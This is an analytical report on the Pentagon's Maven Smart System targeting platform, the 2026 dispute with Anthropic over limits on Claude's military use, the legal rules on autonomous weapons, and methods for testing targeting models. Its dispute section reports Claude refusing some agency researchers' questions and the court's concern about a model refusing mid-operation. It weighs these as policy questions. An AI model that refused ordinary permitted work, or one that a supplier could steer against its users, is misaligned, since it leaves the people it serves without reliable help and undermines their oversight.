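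Feinberg wanted the change finished by the end of September, but there is no public confirmation that it was, and it is safest to assume that the transition is still under way. In August, DefenseScoop's *Pentagon appoints new Maven Smart System program director* (2026) reported that Army Colonel Molly Solsbury had taken charge of the programme. A Pentagon official said then that the department was still evaluating "programmatic options". Leaders had also floated a new office that would merge MSS with another CDAO system, Edge Data Mesh, in a larger program of record. Three weeks after the deadline, *Marine Corps moves to expand Maven Smart System account access* (Vincent, 2026) described MSS as still "evolving into" the cornerstone of the military's command network.

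Use of the system has grown whatever its formal status.

| Measure | Earlier | Later |
|---|---|---|
| Ceiling of Palantir's MSS contract | $480 million (May 2024) | Nearly $1.3 billion, through 2029 (May 2025) |
| Combatant commands with MSS | Five under the first contract (2024) | All (March 2026) |
| Users | About 50,000 (January 2026) | Over 100,000 (September 2026) |
| Access in the Marine Corps | Selected units, on the secret network (August 2025) | All commands, on any network they may use (October 2026) |

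*Palantir wins contract to expand access to Project Maven AI tools* (Albon, 2024) reported that the first contract would bring MSS to thousands of users. The figures for 2026 come from James Mazol, Michael's deputy, who is quoted in *More than 100K personnel use Maven Smart System* (Harper, 2026). Mazol linked the growth to the war with Iran. He did not say whether he was counting everyone with an account or only regular users, and the difference could be large. Terrill reports a more useful number from the Marine Corps, which said that some 5,500 Marines had used MSS in a single month last summer.

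A contract ceiling is the most the government may spend under a contract, and actual spending can be far lower. The $2.3 billion request for fiscal year 2027 covers both MSS and its companion system for managing strikes, the Joint Fires Network. DefenseScoop also found a request of more than $1.5 billion to expand access to MSS. The two requests may overlap, so adding them could count some money twice, and Congress can change both. Even the smaller request, which covers a single year, exceeds the existing contract's ceiling through 2029.

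That may help explain why Feinberg ordered the MSS contracts to move to the Army's existing enterprise agreement with Palantir. The agreement has a widely reported ceiling of $10 billion, but it covers Palantir's products for the Army in general. The ceiling limits what the military may buy through the agreement and does not show how much Maven costs.

The growth also makes Palantir harder to replace. A former senior defence official told DefenseScoop that if MSS became the platform all the others depend on, it "would lock them in for a decade". In January, Hegseth had ordered programme managers to insist on open designs, so that another company could replace a component without the main contractor's help. Within weeks, a dispute with the supplier of MSS's language model gave the Pentagon a reason to try replacing a component this way.

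### The dispute with Anthropic

In July 2025 Anthropic and three other American AI companies each signed a contract with the Pentagon worth up to $200 million. *US Federal Government And Anthropic*, a brief for Congress by Harris and Cho, reports that Anthropic's Claude models were used for intelligence analysis, operational planning and cyber operations. Anthropic said in 2024 that it was the first company to put a frontier model (one of the most advanced available) on the government's classified networks.

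The Pentagon then sought the right to use Claude for all lawful purposes. Anthropic asked for two exceptions:

- **Fully autonomous weapons.** The company said that today's frontier models were not reliable enough for this use, and that it would endanger American troops and civilians.
- **Mass domestic surveillance of Americans.** The company called this a violation of fundamental rights.

On their face, neither exception covers the ordinary use of MSS abroad, in which a person decides to strike.

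The talks failed, and on 27 February 2026 President Trump told federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's technology. Hegseth announced that the Pentagon would designate the company a "supply chain risk", a label the government normally applies to firms with ties to foreign adversaries. Hegseth signed the formal determination on 3 March. The military still used Claude to support operations against Iran after the talks collapsed, according to a CNBC report cited in Freedom Bunker's *“Definitely” A Supply Chain Risk* (2026).

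Hegseth had relied on two different statutes, so Anthropic sued in two courts, which reached opposite results.

| | District court, San Francisco | Appeals court, D.C. Circuit |
|---|---|---|
| Date | August 2026 | 25 September 2026 |
| Statute | 10 U.S.C. § 3252 | Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018 |
| Must the supplier have a hostile motive? | Yes | No |
| Result | Designation unlawful | Designation upheld, 2–1 |

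In San Francisco, Judge Rita Lin found that the government had acted from "a desire to make a public example" of Anthropic. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026) explains that she held the designation invalid under the statute and unconstitutional because it retaliated against the company for its public statements on AI policy.

The D.C. Circuit considered the narrower question of whether Hegseth's judgement of the risk was reasonable. Steptoe's *D.C. Circuit Clarifies Scope Of Department Of War’s Exclusion Authority Under FASCSA* (2026) describes the evidence that persuaded the majority. Claude had refused to answer researchers' questions at one agency, and Anthropic had said that a possible Pentagon operation would break its terms of use. The department feared that people could die if a model refused to cooperate during an operation. The dissenting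 judge thought that this statute, too, required malicious intent.

Some of this evidence is weaker than it appears. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer notes that Anthropic later resolved the refusals, and that the government dropped its claim that the company could manipulate the government version of Claude after deployment. The court was deciding only whether the Secretary's fear was reasonable, and the majority thought it enough that Anthropic had trained the model and could in theory send updates. The court did not find that Claude had failed in an operation, or that Anthropic had ever interfered with one.

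In October, Varona (2026) reported in *Anthropic Urges DC Circ. To Revisit Defense Supply Risk Ban* that Anthropic had asked the full D.C. Circuit to rehear the case. Seventeen former national security officials supported the request. They stressed that Hegseth had announced the designation four days before he signed the formal determination, and accused him of finding his reasons afterwards, according to MeriTalk's *Former National Security Officials Warn Anthropic Ruling Threatens Federal AI Procurement*. A think tank aligned with Trump backed the Pentagon, and on 18 November the government opposed a rehearing. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, expects the full court to take the case because it has reversed rulings in favour of the executive in three major cases since 2018. No decision on the request had appeared by 4 December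 2026.

For now, the Pentagon may exclude Claude from its systems and from its contractors' work for it. Michael told CNBC on 20 November that the department was not using Claude for "war activities". CSIS had reported in June that Claude powered the language functions of MSS, so if Michael's statement covers MSS, either another model has replaced Claude or those functions are off. The Pentagon has not publicly identified a replacement.

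### What other suppliers accepted

Other companies quickly filled the gap. Hegseth announced in January that xAI's Grok would be available on the Pentagon's networks, including classified ones. Harris and Cho report that by 1 May the Pentagon had agreed to use models and services from xAI, Google and six other companies in classified systems. The Pentagon has also added OpenAI's and xAI's tools to GenAI.mil, which already offered Google's Gemini. None of this shows which model runs in MSS, because GenAI.mil is a separate system and a model approved for classified use may not be installed in a targeting platform.

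It also doesn't show that these companies sell their models without limits. If the Pentagon kept to Hegseth's timetable, contracts for AI services should now contain the "any lawful use" clause, which rules out the kind of exception Anthropic wanted. A supplier may still publish usage principles, but these don't bind the Pentagon unless the contract repeats them. A limit on uses that are already illegal adds nothing to "any lawful use". To compare OpenAI, Google and xAI with Anthropic properly, one would need to know what each contract forbids that the law allows, and who decides when the two sides disagree.

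The clause also does not remove limits that come from the model's own behaviour. A supplier can agree to every lawful use and still deliver a model that refuses some requests because it learned to refuse them in training. Every company that trains and updates its own model has the kind of influence over it that worried the appeals court. CCIA, a technology trade association, warns in *D.C. Circuit’s Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026) that the ruling widens what can count as a supply chain risk and leaves contractors uncertain. Accepting the Pentagon's terms may therefore protect a supplier less than it appears to.

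### Who should set the limits

The Pentagon bases its position on democratic authority. Voters can remove a president, Congress can change the law and courts can enforce it, but nobody elects the managers of an AI company. If every supplier set its own conditions, the limits on American force would depend on which product a unit was using. The position also has a practical basis, since a commander who has planned an operation around a tool cannot have the supplier object halfway through.

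Michael went further on CNBC, saying that Anthropic's terms excluded battlefield management and weapons development, and that this made the company a risk to a supply chain made up of weapons developers. These limits are much broader than the two exceptions Anthropic described, and they are hard to reconcile with the military's reported use of Claude for operational planning. Michael may have been referring to the company's standard terms of use. Broader limits would strengthen the Pentagon's case that it could not work around them.

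Anthropic's argument about autonomous weapons concerns reliability, which a use's legality doesn't guarantee. A manufacturer can tell an air force not to fly an aircraft above a certain weight without claiming authority over foreign policy, and it probably knows more than the buyer about where the product fails. Anthropic also referred to *today's* models, so its objection could lapse if better evidence became available. However, a supplier judging its own product may be too cautious, or may describe a moral objection as a technical one, though independent tests could settle much of this.

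Its objection to mass surveillance is different, because no test can show whether a democracy should monitor its citizens, and building a language model gives a company no special standing to decide. The argument for leaving the decision to elected government is strongest here. A company may still refuse to sell something it thinks is wrong, as Google did when it left Project Maven in 2018, but it is then acting on conscience rather than expertise. Members of Congress have proposed setting limits by law instead of leaving them to private contracts.

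Both sides also have to distinguish between a limit known in advance and a refusal in the middle of an operation. If the contract rules out use in autonomous weapons, the Pentagon can buy another product for that purpose before anyone depends on the restricted one. An unexpected refusal during a strike could leave troops exposed. The appeals court was concerned with refusals during operations, although the contract negotiations were about limits known in advance.

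Even if the government should have the final say on lawful force, that alone doesn't justify blacklisting a company that disagrees. The Pentagon could have just declined to buy Claude, but the designation also keeps Claude out of what contractors supply. The Pentagon replies that a model that might refuse is just as dangerous in a contractor's product as in its own. That argument is reasonable for software in a weapon or planning system, but much weaker for a contractor's office work.

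The former officials warn that companies will stop setting safeguards if any safeguard the Pentagon dislikes can lead to such a label. They also think that excluding a leading supplier harms the United States in its competition with China, which Hegseth gives as his reason for speed. The warning is plausible but hard to test so soon. The Pentagon found eight other suppliers within about two months, so it has not lacked models. If suppliers have become less willing to tell the Pentagon what their models do badly, that would matter more for safety, but it would be much harder to see from outside.

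The most defensible arrangement seems to be for elected officials to decide what is allowed, suppliers to disclose what their models cannot do reliably, and testers independent of both the supplier and the programme office to check the suppliers' claims. An "any lawful use" clause settles only who decides what is allowed. It would not harm safety if disclosure and independent testing were in place, but Hegseth's strategy treats both usage limits and testing as obstacles.

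### Replacing a model inside a live system

Replacing Claude in MSS takes more than a new licence, even if Palantir's software can run many models, as the company says. The new model must first run on secure hardware. Mazol said in September that secure computing power was one of the department's biggest challenges, because it cannot train a model on classified data in ordinary commercial data centres. An official must then authorise the new model to operate, or accept another office's authorisation.

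Engineers also have to check everything that users have built on the old model. Suppose an intelligence cell has an assistant that summarises overnight reports of missile launchers. Its instructions were written for Claude, and its summaries always put the time of each sighting first. With the same instructions, a new model might put the time last, omit it, or write "launcher" where the reports had "possible launcher". The interface would look the same, and an officer who had learned to trust the summaries would have no obvious reason to read them differently.

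To replace the model carefully, testers would therefore run the old and new models on the same past reports and compare their outputs with answers that analysts have checked. They should count invented details, missed reports and dropped warnings about uncertainty. They should also count refusals, which were the Pentagon's complaint about Claude. They would then try the new model with real users under time pressure, tell those users what had changed and keep a way to turn the function off or return to an earlier version. The supply chain designation makes it hard to keep Claude as that earlier version.

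Contractors have similar work to do. Steptoe reports that the department had already told some of them to remove Anthropic's products from certain systems and deliverables, and expects the department to press harder after the ruling. A contractor that uses another company's software may first have to find out whether that software calls Claude in the background.

The order to stop using Claude gave agencies six months, and for part of that time the military was at war with Iran. Under Hegseth's 30-day rule, the Pentagon is supposed to be able to make a similar switch whenever a supplier releases a better model. An open design can cut the engineering time, but testing is still needed to find out whether the new model makes more mistakes than the old one. The Pentagon has published no results of tests comparing Claude with whatever replaced it in MSS.

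## Which laws and Pentagon rules apply

Under the "any lawful use" clause, the limits on how the military uses AI now depend largely on what the law forbids. Most of the law governing strikes predates AI and applies to the people who decide, whatever software they use. The rules that mention AI come mainly from the executive branch, which can change them on its own.

| Kind of rule | Main examples | Who can change it |
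|---|---|---|
| Treaty and customary law | The law of war | States, by new treaties or a change in general practice |
| Statute | Duties to report to Congress on autonomous weapons | Congress |
| Presidential memorandum | The June 2026 memorandum on AI in national security | The President |
| Pentagon directive | Directive 3000.09 on autonomy in weapons | Pentagon leaders, who must tell Congress |
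| Memo or principle | The 2020 ethical principles, the 2021 Responsible AI tenets, the January 2026 strategy | The Secretary or deputy secretary, by another memo |

A memo from the Secretary also binds people in the department, but he can replace it at any time. A principle such as "reliable" gives a programme office more discretion than a rule requiring three named officials to sign off.

### What the law of war requires of someone acting on AI advice

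The most detailed version of the rules on attacks is in Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions, a 1977 treaty that the United States signed but never ratified. The United States does accept the core of three of the treaty's rules as customary law, which binds states because they generally follow it and regard it as obligatory. These rules would apply if, for example, MSS labeled a vehicle beside a warehouse as a missile launcher and an officer had to decide whether to attack.

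Distinction means the officer may aim only at fighters, at civilians while they take a direct part in the fighting, and at military objectives. An object is a military objective if it contributes effectively to the enemy's military action and destroying it would bring a definite military advantage. A vision model has classified only the vehicle's appearance, so the officer has to judge what the vehicle is and how the enemy is using it, with the yellow box as one piece of evidence.

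Proportionality forbids an attack if the expected harm to civilians would be excessive compared with the concrete and direct military advantage. Software can estimate how many people a bomb would kill in the warehouse, but somebody still has to judge how much destroying this launcher today matters and whether that justifies the deaths. The Pentagon's ban on deciding such cases solely by a numerical process is consistent with this rule.

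The duty to take precautions applies before and during an attack. Planners must do what is feasible to verify the target, choose a weapon and a time that reduce civilian harm, and warn civilians if circumstances permit. They must call off the attack if the target turns out to be civilian or the harm would be excessive. For the officer using MSS, this could mean checking how old the sighting is, watching the raw video, and finding out whether a second report is independent. It could also mean choosing a slower aircraft with a smaller bomb over the top-ranked one.

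AI can make some of this easier. In a 2018 paper cited in the Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2026), the US government argued that automated identification and tracking could let weapons strike more accurately, with less risk to civilians. If software saves an hour of copying coordinates, staff can also use that time for more checks.

The law requires commanders to act reasonably on the information available at the time, but it sets no percentage of certainty they must reach. If tests have shown that a model often mislabels farm trucks as launchers at dusk, a commander who knows this and strikes at dusk on the label alone would struggle to defend the decision as reasonable. But if nobody measured the error, or nobody told the commander the result, the commander may have acted lawfully even if the strike killed a farmer. The failure would then lie with the people who fielded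 the model, and the rules on attacks apply to them much less directly.

### Legal review of new weapons

Lawyers also examine a weapon before anyone uses it. Parties to Protocol I must determine whether a new weapon, means or method of warfare would be illegal in some or all circumstances. The United States conducts similar reviews under its own directives. Reviewers ask whether a treaty bans the weapon, whether it causes needless suffering and whether forces can aim it at a military target. They assess the weapon's intended use in general, so a favourable review does not make any particular strike lawful.

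Software can need a legal review. Under the U.S. Code's *Notification requirements for cyber weapons*, the Secretary must report to Congress every quarter on the legality reviews of any cyber capability "intended for use as a weapon". MSS is harder to call a weapon than a program that shuts down an enemy radar directly, because MSS passes information and orders to people and units that then act.

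The Pentagon already gives some non-weapons a lighter legal review. According to ExecutiveGov's *Hegseth's Memo Targets Barriers to Counter-UAS Employment*, a September 2026 memo on drone defences sets a 10-day target for legal review of a weapon, once lawyers have the information they need. Systems that are not weapons, such as passive sensors, will not face extensive review. The memo doesn't cover MSS, but by the same reasoning MSS would probably not face extensive review either.

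The contrary argument is that a "method of warfare" is broader than a weapon, so a platform that changes how a whole force finds and chooses its targets might count as one. But the phrase comes from a treaty that the United States has not ratified, and it isn't publicly known whether MSS has had any legal review.

### Directive 3000.09

The Pentagon's main rule on autonomy in weapons is Directive 3000.09, whose latest public version is the Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023). According to the Congressional Research Service, US policy does not prohibit autonomous weapons, and the directive sets out the tests and approvals they need. News reports sometimes wrongly describe the directive as a ban.

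The categories depend on who selects the target. A semi-autonomous weapon engages only individual targets or "specific target groups" that an operator has selected. An autonomous weapon selects its own targets. If an operator can watch and stop it, the Pentagon calls it "operator-supervised" but still classes it as autonomous. A particular formation of enemy tanks is a specific target group, but a model of tank is not. An operator who sends a drone to attack any tank of a certain model in a valley has therefore not selected a target under this definition.

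Weapons in all these categories must allow "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". A US government paper of August 2018, quoted by the Congressional Research Service, calls "appropriate" a flexible term whose meaning can differ between weapons, settings and even functions of the same weapon. People must be involved in deciding how, when, where and why to use the weapon, but they don't have to control it manually. A commander who studies an area and sends in a radar-hunting drone for 30 minutes may have exercised enough judgment, even though nobody approves the particular radar it hits.

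This flexibility is practical because a ship's crew may have only seconds to stop a missile, while a drone can circle a town for hours. But it also makes the standard hard to fail. Just Security's July 2026 analysis, *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul*, notes that the phrase has no formal or agreed definition.

Other requirements are more concrete. A weapon must finish its attack within the time and area its commander intended. If it cannot, it must stop or prompt the operator for input. Trained operators must be able to see which actions are theirs and which are the system's, and to switch functions on and off. Developers must test the weapon under realistic conditions. The goal is to reduce unintended engagements to "acceptable levels while meeting mission objectives", so developers do not have to reach the lowest possible risk.

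Autonomous weapons also need approval from three senior officials before formal development and again before fielding. The Under Secretary for Policy and the Vice Chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff take part in both reviews. The Under Secretary for Research and Engineering joins them for the first, and the Under Secretary for Acquisition and Sustainment for the second. Before fielding, the officials must verify, among other things, that lawyers have completed their review and that engineers can reprogram the system quickly enough to correct unintended behaviour. A weapon must go through both reviews again if its algorithms, targets or operating environment change substantially beyond what the officials approved.

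Four kinds of weapon are exempt from the senior review:

- Semi-autonomous weapons with no mode in which they are meant to work autonomously.
- Operator-supervised weapons that defend bases or crewed platforms against sudden or massed attacks, by engaging objects such as missiles.
- Operator-supervised weapons that defend deployed uncrewed vehicles or vessels, again by engaging objects.
- Weapons that use only non-lethal, non-kinetic force against objects, such as jamming.

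The defensive exemptions reflect long practice. *Hands on the Trigger* (2026), a paper from the AI policy advocacy group ARI, lists the Phalanx gun and the Aegis and Patriot air-defence systems among weapons that can select and engage targets under defined conditions without a person firing each shot. Their supervised use against incoming missiles would fit the exemption. The Harpy, also on the list, searches for radars to attack, so an American version would need the senior review.

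In cases of urgent military need, the deputy secretary can waive the senior review. The waiver does not cover the directive's separate section on testing, and no Pentagon official can waive the law of war. The directive binds only the Pentagon. Human Rights Watch (2023) noted that it leaves out the CIA, which has played an active part in using armed drones. The group also urged the Pentagon to limit waivers and make its reviews transparent.

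### Whether the Pentagon has revised the directive

In June 2026 President Trump ordered the Pentagon to update Directive 3000.09 within 90 days and review it every year. He did so in *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), which sets AI policy for the Pentagon and the intelligence agencies. Just Security described the update as still pending on 24 July, and the deadline passed by the end of September.

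As far as is known, the Pentagon has not publicly announced a new version of the directive. The 2023 text is a reasonable one to work from for now, although the Pentagon could have finished a revision without publicising it. Congress would probably hear first, because *FY2024 NDAA, Section 251* (2023), listed in the AGORA database of AI laws, requires the Pentagon to inform the congressional defence committees of any change to the directive. The Congressional Research Service gives the time limit as 30 days.

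### Why a system that only recommends targets can fall outside

The Department of Defense excludes "autonomous or semi-autonomous systems that are not weapon systems" from the directive. MSS carries no warhead, and a person uses it to choose a target and send an order to a unit that has the weapon. On that reading, MSS is not a weapon system and the directive doesn't cover it, even if MSS helped choose every target in a campaign.

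The directive's definition of a semi-autonomous weapon includes weapons that use autonomy for "cuing potential targets to operators" and for prioritising the targets that operators select. MSS also points out potential targets and helps users rank their options. The directive applies if a missile battery's own computer does this work, but probably not if the same code runs on a separate platform that sends orders to the battery.

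The directive takes the term "weapon system" from the Pentagon's military dictionary, which defines it as a weapon together with the related equipment, people and services it needs to be self-sufficient. The argument that MSS and the aircraft it directs form one such system seems weak for now, because a pilot can bomb a launcher without MSS, as pilots did for decades. It would become stronger if units lost the ability to work without MSS.

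Even if the Pentagon accepted that argument, MSS would count as semi-autonomous and would not need the senior review. But it would have to follow the directive's rules on realistic testing and understandable displays. The armed services would have to certify that operators had been trained to exercise judgment, and lawyers would have to review the system. These ordinary safeguards are probably more useful for MSS than approval from three senior officials.

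AI agents are harder to classify. A Just Security article describes software that would plan and carry out several steps of an operation, and says it is unclear where this would fall in the Pentagon's categories. The article also says that autonomy may come to lie in a network of connected platforms, while the directive has weapon systems assessed one at a time.

### What Congress has enacted

Congress has so far mostly asked for information about autonomous weapons. It requires notice of changes to the directive and an annual report through 2029 on the approval and deployment of lethal autonomous weapons. The defence authorisation act for fiscal year 2026 requires that report to cover legal reviews as well.

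The same act requires the Secretary to notify the defence committees in writing within 30 days of issuing any waiver under Directive 3000.09 or its successor, according to the enacted text in AGORA's *National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2026, Section 1061*. The notice must give the reason for the waiver, describe the weapon or technology, and state the expected duration. It must be unclassified but may include a classified annex. The requirement is now permanent law, codified in the U.S. Code as *Notification requirements for waivers issued under Department of Defense guidance*. Congress learns of a waiver after it is issued, cannot veto it under this provision, and does not have to publish the notice.

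Section 1061 does not require a person to authorise a target or a launch. The Congressional Research Service mentions no general requirement of this kind in its March 2026 account of the act and US policy, and it still lists limits on using autonomous weapons "without human involvement" as a question for Congress. The act is very long and may contain narrower rules for particular weapons. But any claim that it requires human approval of every strike is doubtful unless it cites a section with that requirement.

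Congress has legislated even less on tools like MSS. The Congressional Research Service's *Pentagon-Anthropic Dispute over Autonomous Weapon Systems* (April 2026) reported that Congress had not legislated on the department's use of AI models or on the models' reliability. The 2026 act does place other requirements on the managers of AI programmes.

The duty to report waivers may also have a gap. Section 1061 covers waivers "under" Directive 3000.09. If the Barrier Removal Board waived part of the directive, the Pentagon could argue that the waiver came under Hegseth's January strategy and did not have to be reported. No such case is publicly known, and Congress could close the gap by changing a few words.

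Two bills from June 2026 would go further, but neither is law. Chris Coons and Jack Reed's bill (U.S. Senate, 2026) would require review and verification of both autonomous weapons and "artificial intelligence capabilities", a phrase that might cover MSS. Adam Schiff's bill, *S. 4697* (U.S. Senate, 2026), would set design and safety requirements for autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons.

### The ethical principles and the Responsible AI tenets

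The Pentagon's five AI ethical principles describe properties that its AI and the people using it should have.

| Principle | What it requires | Example in targeting |
|---|---|---|
| Responsible | People use judgment and care, and remain responsible | The officer who approves a strike answers for it and can't blame the ranking |
| Equitable | Deliberate steps to minimise unintended bias | Engineers check whether a model trained on desert images makes more mistakes in farmland |
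| Traceable | Staff understand the AI, and its data and methods are open to audit | An analyst can get from a target record back to the image and the model version |
| Reliable | Defined uses, with testing for those uses throughout the system's life | A command doesn't search for launchers with a model that testers tried only on tanks |
| Governable | Staff can detect unintended behaviour and switch the system off | A unit can turn off a model that starts boxing buses and keep the rest of MSS running |

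The six Responsible AI tenets concern how the department should organise itself to put the principles into practice.

| Tenet | Example in targeting |
|---|---|
| Responsible AI governance | A named official decides whether to keep using a model with a known fault |
| Warfighter trust | Operators learn when a model tends to fail as well as which buttons to press |
| AI product and acquisition lifecycle | The contract requires new tests before the supplier replaces a model |
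| Requirements validation | Before buying, a command sets the highest rate of false detections it can accept |
| Responsible AI ecosystem | Allies who use the same model share the errors they find |
| AI workforce | Each command has staff who can tell a model error from a faulty sensor |

GAO's *Artificial Intelligence*, an October 2026 report to Congress, traces the principles to a February 2020 memo from the Secretary of Defense and the tenets to a May 2021 memo from the deputy secretary. A 2022 plan divided the tenets into 64 pieces of work, and it is up to auditors to determine how much of that work the department has completed.

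For weapons, the principles have a firmer basis than a memo. In Directive 3000.09, the Department of Defense repeats all five and requires the AI in autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons to be consistent with them. If the directive doesn't cover MSS, the principles bind the software that recommends a target less firmly than the software that guides the missile to it.

Hegseth's January strategy leaves both older memos in place. Its demand for models without suppliers' usage limits does not contradict a principle such as "reliable". If a programme office found a conflict, it would presumably follow the newer memo.

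### The 2024 national security framework

The 2024 framework on AI in national security almost certainly no longer applies. The Biden administration issued it alongside National Security Memorandum 25, and it prohibited some uses of AI and required extra safeguards for high-impact ones. President Trump's NSPM-11 rescinds and replaces that memorandum "and associated guidance". It does not name the framework, but it is hard to see what else the phrase would mean. The Pentagon's ethical principles are four years older than the memorandum and do not depend on it.

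In NSPM-11, the White House ordered a new governance policy within 90 days, along with a classified annex, so outsiders may never see all of the replacement. The memorandum requires AI to be reliable, robust, steerable and controllable, and calls for rigorous testing. It also makes commanders accountable for obligations concerning free speech, ideological bias, unlawful surveillance and Americans' privacy. It describes reducing harm to civilians as a benefit AI can bring, but adds no new duty concerning it.

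### Three systems classified

The first system is MSS, used as officials describe it, with a person choosing each target. The second is a drone that locks on to a target its operator has picked. Just Security cites early versions of the Switchblade 600, which operators largely flew themselves but which could keep pursuing the selected target if the data link failed. The third is an American attack drone that searches for and picks its own targets, as Russia's V2U reportedly does.

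| Rule | MSS | Drone locked on to a chosen target | Drone that chooses its own target |
|---|---|---|---|
| Law of war | Binds the people using it | Binds the people using it | Binds the people using it |
| NSPM-11 | Applies | Applies | Applies |
| Legal review as a weapon | Probably not required | Required | Required, with a preliminary review before development |
| Directive 3000.09 | Probably outside | Covered as semi-autonomous | Covered as autonomous |
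| Senior review | No | No | Twice, unless waived |
| Five ethical principles | Through the 2020 memo | Through the directive | Through the directive |
| Special reports to Congress on autonomy | None known | None, unless it has an autonomous mode | Annual report, and notice of any waiver |

A drone that can work autonomously does not always need the senior review. According to Just Security, Anduril's Altius drones can carry out a whole mission alone, but the company's chief executive said in 2023 that an operator still decided whether to attack. The Pentagon can skip the review if it never intends to use such a drone in an autonomous mode, but otherwise the review applies, even if operators usually decide whether to attack.

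A drone could also change categories in flight. In another of Just Security's examples, a commander sends a drone swarm against a tank formation that scouts saw 20 minutes earlier, and the formation scatters before the swarm arrives. It is unclear whether the drones may hunt the tanks one by one, because they would then be deciding which tanks had belonged to the formation.

Connecting two of the systems could have the same effect. If engineers let MSS send its detections straight to the lock-on drone, and the drone attacked without anyone choosing among them, the combination would select and engage targets without further intervention by an operator. It would then seem to meet the Pentagon's definition of an autonomous weapon system and to need the senior review, even though neither system needed it alone.

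## Testing a targeting system before it is used

MSS may fall outside the Pentagon's directive on autonomous weapons, but other testing rules cover AI whether or not it is part of a weapon. The most specific is *DoD Manual 5000.101* (2024), on operational testing of AI-enabled and autonomous systems. It covers systems that the Pentagon buys through its acquisition process, including by the faster routes, so it should cover MSS, which is a program of record.

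### Which rules are binding

Pentagon instructions and manuals set out what is required, while guidebooks explain how to do it, according to CSIAC (2025), a Pentagon information centre. The manual on AI is binding and implements the Department of Defense's general rule on operational testing, *DoD Instruction 5000.98* (2024). The department's *Developmental Test and Evaluation of Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Systems Guidebook* (2025) is advisory.

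Developmental testing helps engineers find and fix faults while they build a system. Operational testing checks whether ordinary users can do their jobs with the system in realistic conditions, which is closer to what a commander would want to know.

Even the manual makes some of the testing optional. Testers "may" examine an AI model on its own, but they must test it as part of the whole system. The office of the Director of Operational Test and Evaluation (DOT&E) can approve exceptions for the programmes it oversees, and the Barrier Removal Board could apparently waive the manual.

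The largest gap concerns language models. The Department of Defense excludes generative AI from the manual until methods for testing it mature, and the guidebook leaves the subject to later editions. The rules therefore fit the parts of MSS that use language models much less well than its other parts.

| Part of MSS | Kind of software | Position under the manual |
|---|---|---|
| Boxing objects in imagery | Machine learning from labelled examples | Covered, and the manual's main focus |
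| Ranking aircraft for a target | Not public; possibly fixed rules | Covered as part of the whole system |
| Summarising reports, drafting plans | Large language model | Excluded for now |

If the ranking follows fixed rules, ordinary software tests would be enough, because engineers can read the rules and check the arithmetic. A vision model may have hundreds of millions of parameters, and no one can tell from reading them what it will do with a new image. The Department of Defense concedes in its guidebook that comprehensive testing is no longer feasible for many AI components. Small changes in the input can change the output, so a good test result may not hold in the next situation.

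### Stating the task and finding honest data

"Find missile launchers" is too vague to test. Testers need to know the types of launcher, the sensor, the altitude, the terrain, the light and the weather, and how many misses and false alarms the users can accept. The guidebook therefore recommends bringing in testers while officials are still writing the requirements. The manual requires the test strategy to include a model card, a short document on the model's capabilities, limits and results.

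Each programme defines its own required performance, and the manual doesn't set a pass mark. "The model met its requirements" therefore means little to an outsider who doesn't know them.

Testers then need images on which they already know the right answer. The Department of Defense distinguishes four sets:

- Developers train the model on the training set.
- They use the validation set to tune it.
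- Developers and testers share a test set, so that both measure the same thing.
- Testers keep an independent test set to themselves. It must have no item in common with the other three, and must include examples unlike those the model learned from.

The last set matters most, because a model can do well on familiar images and fail on slightly different ones. In December 2021 Defense One reported on an experimental Air Force algorithm trained to recognise a missile in images taken by one sensor at an oblique angle. The Air Force then tried it on images of several missiles taken by another sensor from almost directly overhead. The algorithm's estimate of its own accuracy was about 90 percent, but its actual accuracy was perhaps 25 percent, according to Major General Daniel Simpson.

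For a model that detects launchers, a realistic independent test set would include images of farm trucks, decoys, launchers under nets and half-hidden vehicles, in the seasons and places where the military expects to fight. Real images of a rare enemy launcher may be scarce. The manual allows synthetic images, but testers must state which images are synthetic. A model that detects launchers in synthetic images may still miss real ones.

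### Precision, recall and rare targets

Recall and precision are especially useful measures for a model that searches for targets. Recall is the share of real targets that the model finds, and precision is the share of its alerts that are right. The manual requires a programme's test strategy to include both, along with accuracy, which is the share of all classifications that are correct.

Suppose a model examines 10,000 objects, of which 100 are military targets. It finds 90 of the targets and wrongly flags 198 (2 percent) of the other 9,900 objects.

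| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Military targets | 90 | 10 | 100 |
| Other objects | 198 | 9,702 | 9,900 |
| Total | 288 | 9,712 | 10,000 |

The model's recall is 90 percent, but its precision is only 31 percent, because only 90 of its 288 alerts identify real targets. Its accuracy is 98 percent, but a model that never flagged anything would score 99 percent on the same objects.

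Precision is low here because real targets are rare. If *b* is the share of objects that are targets, *r* the recall and *f* the share of other objects that the model wrongly flags, then:

precision = *rb* / (*rb* + *f*(1 − *b*))

The same model's precision rises to 83 percent where one object in 10 is a target and falls to about 4 percent where one in 1,000 is. A score from a test range full of tanks is therefore a poor guide to how many alerts will be right over a city. Commanders need to know the expected precision where they plan to use the model, which depends partly on how many real targets are there, and nobody knows that number exactly.

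Engineers can also trade one measure against the other. If the model draws a box only when it is very confident, it will raise fewer false alarms but miss more targets. A unit trying to detect missiles about to launch at its own base might accept many false alarms. False alarms are more dangerous when the model is nominating targets to bomb, although an analyst should still catch most of them.

### How many trials are enough

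For precision to reach 90 percent in the main example without a loss of recall, the model could make at most 10 false alerts among the 9,900 other objects, an error rate of about 0.1 percent. Showing that it performs this well requires a large test.

Testers who see no errors in 3,000 independent trials can claim, with 95 percent confidence, that the true error rate is below 0.1 percent. If the rate were exactly 0.1 percent, the chance of completing *n* trials without an error would be 0.999 to the power of *n*, which drops to 5 percent at about 3,000 trials. If testers see a single error, they need more than 4,700 trials in total to make the same claim.

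The trials also have to be independent. Three thousand frames of the same truck on the same road are closer to one trial than to 3,000, because whatever confuses the model in the first frame will probably confuse it in the rest. A result for daylight doesn't cover dusk or snow, so supporting separate claims about five conditions would take about 15,000 error-free trials.

Estimates of recall have the same problem, since their uncertainty depends on the number of real targets in the test. A model that finds 90 of 100 targets could have a true recall of about 83 to 94 percent.

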